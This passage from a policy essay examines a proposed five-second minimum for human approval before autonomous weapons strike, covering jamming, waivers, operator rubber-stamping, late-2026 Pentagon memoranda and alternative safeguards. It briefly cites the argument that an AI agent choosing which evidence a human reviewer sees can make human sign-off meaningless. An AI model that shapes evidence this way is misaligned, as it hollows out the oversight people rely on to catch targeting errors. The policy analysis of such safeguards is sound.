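They would let software make that judgment if it were good enough, and they compare such software with driverless cars. Over 56.7 million miles, Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A similar record for weapons that choose ground targets would weaken the case for a final human check, but it would have to come from many battlefields, against enemies trying to fool the software.

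### An enemy that does not wait

Military planners often describe combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the faster side gains an advantage. Wesley and Poynton warn that rivals may not accept the limits the United States adopts, and write that "unilateral restraint is not arms control". ARI concedes that waiting would put American forces at a disadvantage against an enemy that had not accepted the same limits.

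The five-second minimum delays firing by less than five seconds if the operator would have taken some time to decide anyway. An operator who needs four seconds is delayed by one second, and one who needs six is not delayed. Much of the disadvantage against an enemy weapon that fires without anyone's approval comes from having a person decide at all, so abolishing the minimum would not remove that part.

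Whether the delay changes the outcome depends on how long the target can be hit:

time to spare = time the target is exposed − time to find and recommend it − weapon's flight time

| Target (illustrative figures) | Exposed | Finding and recommending | Flight | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply truck on an open road | 600 s | 10 s | 20 s | 570 s |
| Rocket launcher that stays put for three minutes after firing | 180 s | 20 s | 60 s | 100 s |
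| Truck crossing a gap between buildings | 12 s | 2 s | 6 s | 4 s |
| Armed robot that comes round a corner and fires three seconds later | 3 s | 1 s | Almost none | About 2 s |

A five-second minimum would change the outcome of only the last two engagements. A drone can often follow the truck to the next gap and try again, so the minimum may only delay that strike briefly. The robot is a more serious case because it shoots back. If it faces an American robot, the Americans may lose their machine, and any soldiers walking behind it may be killed. The emergency override would help only if the operator could use it within two seconds.

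The mandatory waits add up to little time over a day. A headquarters that handles 1,000 recommendations a day would spend at most 5,000 seconds on them, or about 83 minutes for one operator. Split among ten operators, that is a little over eight minutes each.

An enemy that fires automatically also takes risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) quotes Scharre's warning that adversaries can exploit an autonomous system once they can predict its behaviour. If a weapon always fires at a certain heat pattern, an opponent can use cheap decoys to make it waste missiles and reveal its position. An American operator might notice that the supposed tank has left no tracks. Neither ARI nor Wesley and Poynton give figures for how often such mistakes would outweigh the benefit of speed.

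### When the link is gone

If the minimum window also requires someone's approval, the system may not attack new targets while the communications link is down, unless someone has waived the minimum.

The most serious objection to ARI's plan is that drones can lose contact with their operators. ARI itself cites a 2016 study by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, that calls lost communications "a primary driver" of autonomy. A ban would also encourage jamming, because an enemy could stop American drones from attacking without shooting any of them down. Hepworth and colleagues argue that giving machines authority in advance makes a force more resilient when communications fail, and they are probably right.

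Designers can avoid some of these losses. In Ukraine, some drones unroll a fibre-optic cable behind them, so radio jamming cannot cut the link, although the cable limits their range and can snag. Operators can also approve targets in advance when they expect to lose contact, as in the raid.

The danger of letting a jammed weapon continue depends heavily on its target. Harpy-class munitions, which ARI lists among the autonomous weapons that militaries have used for decades, are drones that search an area for enemy radar signals. An air-defence radar is much easier to tell from civilian traffic than a military truck is. The Secretary of Defense could therefore reasonably waive approval for a drone that hunts radars over empty country, but should be far more reluctant to waive it for one that hunts trucks near a town.

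Under the rule, a jammed drone without a waiver would still have to let a real enemy convoy pass, and that convoy might later kill American soldiers. Congress should accept that risk openly if it adopts the rule, because a waiver for every jammed drone would remove human approval when nobody could correct a mistake.

### Sitting through the countdown

Crews may come to treat the five seconds as a formality, and the results of experiments on delay are too mixed to rule this out. A countdown might also make a careless approval look careful, since the log would record that the operator took the full legal time.

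The operator could then take the blame for an error that nobody could have seen on the screen. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The Army board that wanted to reprimand the Patriot director in 2003 came close to treating him this way.

Davidovic compares the problem to a prosecutor who relies on a police officer's file. The file shows that the suspect owned the right type of gun and that someone resembling him was nearby, but the officer has left out a video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor makes the final decision, but the wrongful charge results largely from the officer's choice of evidence, and five more seconds with the same file would not help her avoid it.

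Davidovic concludes that when a language-model agent has chosen the evidence, human sign-off is "little more than window-dressing". But she accepts that people can reduce the risks of other systems, including some software that recognises objects and identifies targets. The console on ARI's destroyer could be in either group, depending on whether the officer can see the original images and signals as well as the software's summary.

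Removing the minimum, though, would let operators approve by habit after one second instead of five, without making them more attentive. A better response is to measure whether they are checking each recommendation. Airport X-ray machines sometimes show screeners a false image of a weapon to see if they notice it. Military trainers could run 500 recommendations through a simulator, make 20 of them wrong and count how many the operators refuse.

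Trainers could repeat the exercise with no minimum, a minimum of five seconds and a minimum of ten. If operators caught eight errors with no minimum, nine with five seconds and 16 with ten, Congress would have a good reason to reconsider ARI's number. If the results barely changed, the money would be better spent on improving displays.

### The Pentagon's direction in late 2026

The Pentagon has been trying to remove delays, though most are very different from the one ARI wants to add. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the September memorandum on counter-drone weapons requires officials to treat slow approvals as an operational risk. According to ExecutiveGov, every approval step must have an owner and a deadline. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates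 counter-drone work. If nobody answers within 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office.

Hegseth's corrected copy of 5 November kept this approach. Vincent reports that officials must record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The corrections mainly removed references to a particular deputy general counsel and changed how completed legal reviews reach the department's lawyers.

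The memorandum asks commanders to weigh the danger of delay, but it concerns approval of equipment and does not tell crews to fire sooner. It shortens safety and legal reviews and aims to speed up approval of radio frequencies and network connections. In its announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the Pentagon specifies that the rules on operational use remain unchanged. Commanders' authority to act against drones inside the United States comes from separate guidance that Hegseth signed in December 2025, which the Department of War says replaced about ten older memoranda.

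A five-second minimum would therefore not contradict the memorandum. The two could still work against each other, because an official who has to justify every refusal has a reason to approve doubtful equipment. Congress could offset this by requiring anyone who approves a weapon despite a known fault to sign an explanation.

Hurrying also carries risks. In February 2026, border officials used a Pentagon laser near Fort Bliss, Texas, against what they took for drug cartels' drones, but the targets were metallic party balloons, according to The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*. Balloons drift slowly, so the crew may well have had more than five seconds to look. A better camera or a call to another observer might have helped more than a compulsory wait.

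Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would put the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the department plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. Congress must authorise a new unified command, but the project's leaders wrote that if no legislation passes, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers.

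Congress could attach a decision window or a testing requirement to that authorisation. ARI argues that such conditions become harder to impose once programmes have supporters and forces depend on the equipment. Lawmakers have another reason not to wait, because the department is willing to proceed without new legislation.

### What the alternatives would catch

The table compares a five-second window with five other safeguards. The ratings are rough judgments based on accidents and examples, not measurements.

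| Safeguard | Software unsuited to the region | Crew misunderstands the weapon's mode | Faulty friend-or-foe equipment | Bus arrives after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification before purchase | Often | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Realistic testing | Often | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Operator training | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Named responsible commander | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |
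| Limits on area and duration | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Often |
| Five-second window with approval | Rarely | Only with a visible countdown | Rarely | Often, if the display shows the bus |

Certification, ARI's second proposal, would require AI systems to meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before the Pentagon buys them. Each system's "model card" would list gaps in the training data and the conditions in which the system is expected to perform worse. ARI gives the example of software trained on overhead images of Houston, which may perform poorly in Germany or Russia. A commander in Germany could learn this from the card before launch, whereas an operator with five seconds to review a wrong answer marked as high-confidence might not notice the error.

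Major software updates would need a new certificate, and the office that issues it should be independent of the people buying the system. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* gives one manager authority over acquisition decisions for many uncrewed programmes, with instructions to deliver them rapidly. The Pentagon's test office would be a better choice than that manager, if Congress restores the office's budget.

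Testing can reveal failures that a contractor did not know about or chose not to list. Davidovic recommends testing people and machines together, with teams that deliberately try to break the system. Such tests could have exposed the confusion over Patriot's automatic mode before 2003. But testers cannot try every combination of faults, and few would have thought to try the one that occurred aboard the USS Gettysburg.

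Training determines how well an operator uses the available seconds. A crew that has practised with false missile tracks is more likely to compare speed and altitude before firing, but training cannot make up for information that the sensors have not collected.

**Naming a responsible commander** helps mainly before an engagement, because an officer who will have to answer for a gun's mistakes has a strong reason to check the surroundings before switching it to automatic mode. Wesley and Poynton want commanders to remain legally accountable for the mission, the types of target and the limits. Holding commanders accountable for a fault they had no way to learn about would be unfair and not much of a deterrent.

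Limits on area and duration still work when the communications link fails. Suppose a civilian vehicle enters a search area at random about once every ten hours. A drone that searches for an hour has roughly a 10 percent chance of encountering one, and shortening the search to ten minutes reduces that to just under 2 percent. Neither figure includes the chance that the drone would mistake the vehicle for a target. Shorter missions also find fewer real targets, so commanders will not always want them.

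If a bus does enter the area, its passengers depend on the software recognising it or on a person seeing it in time. Certification and testing may have made the software better at this, but an operator watching live video could still catch a mistake. Five seconds would often be enough to recognise a bus in daylight, but would be much less useful if the camera showed only a warm shape on a dark road.
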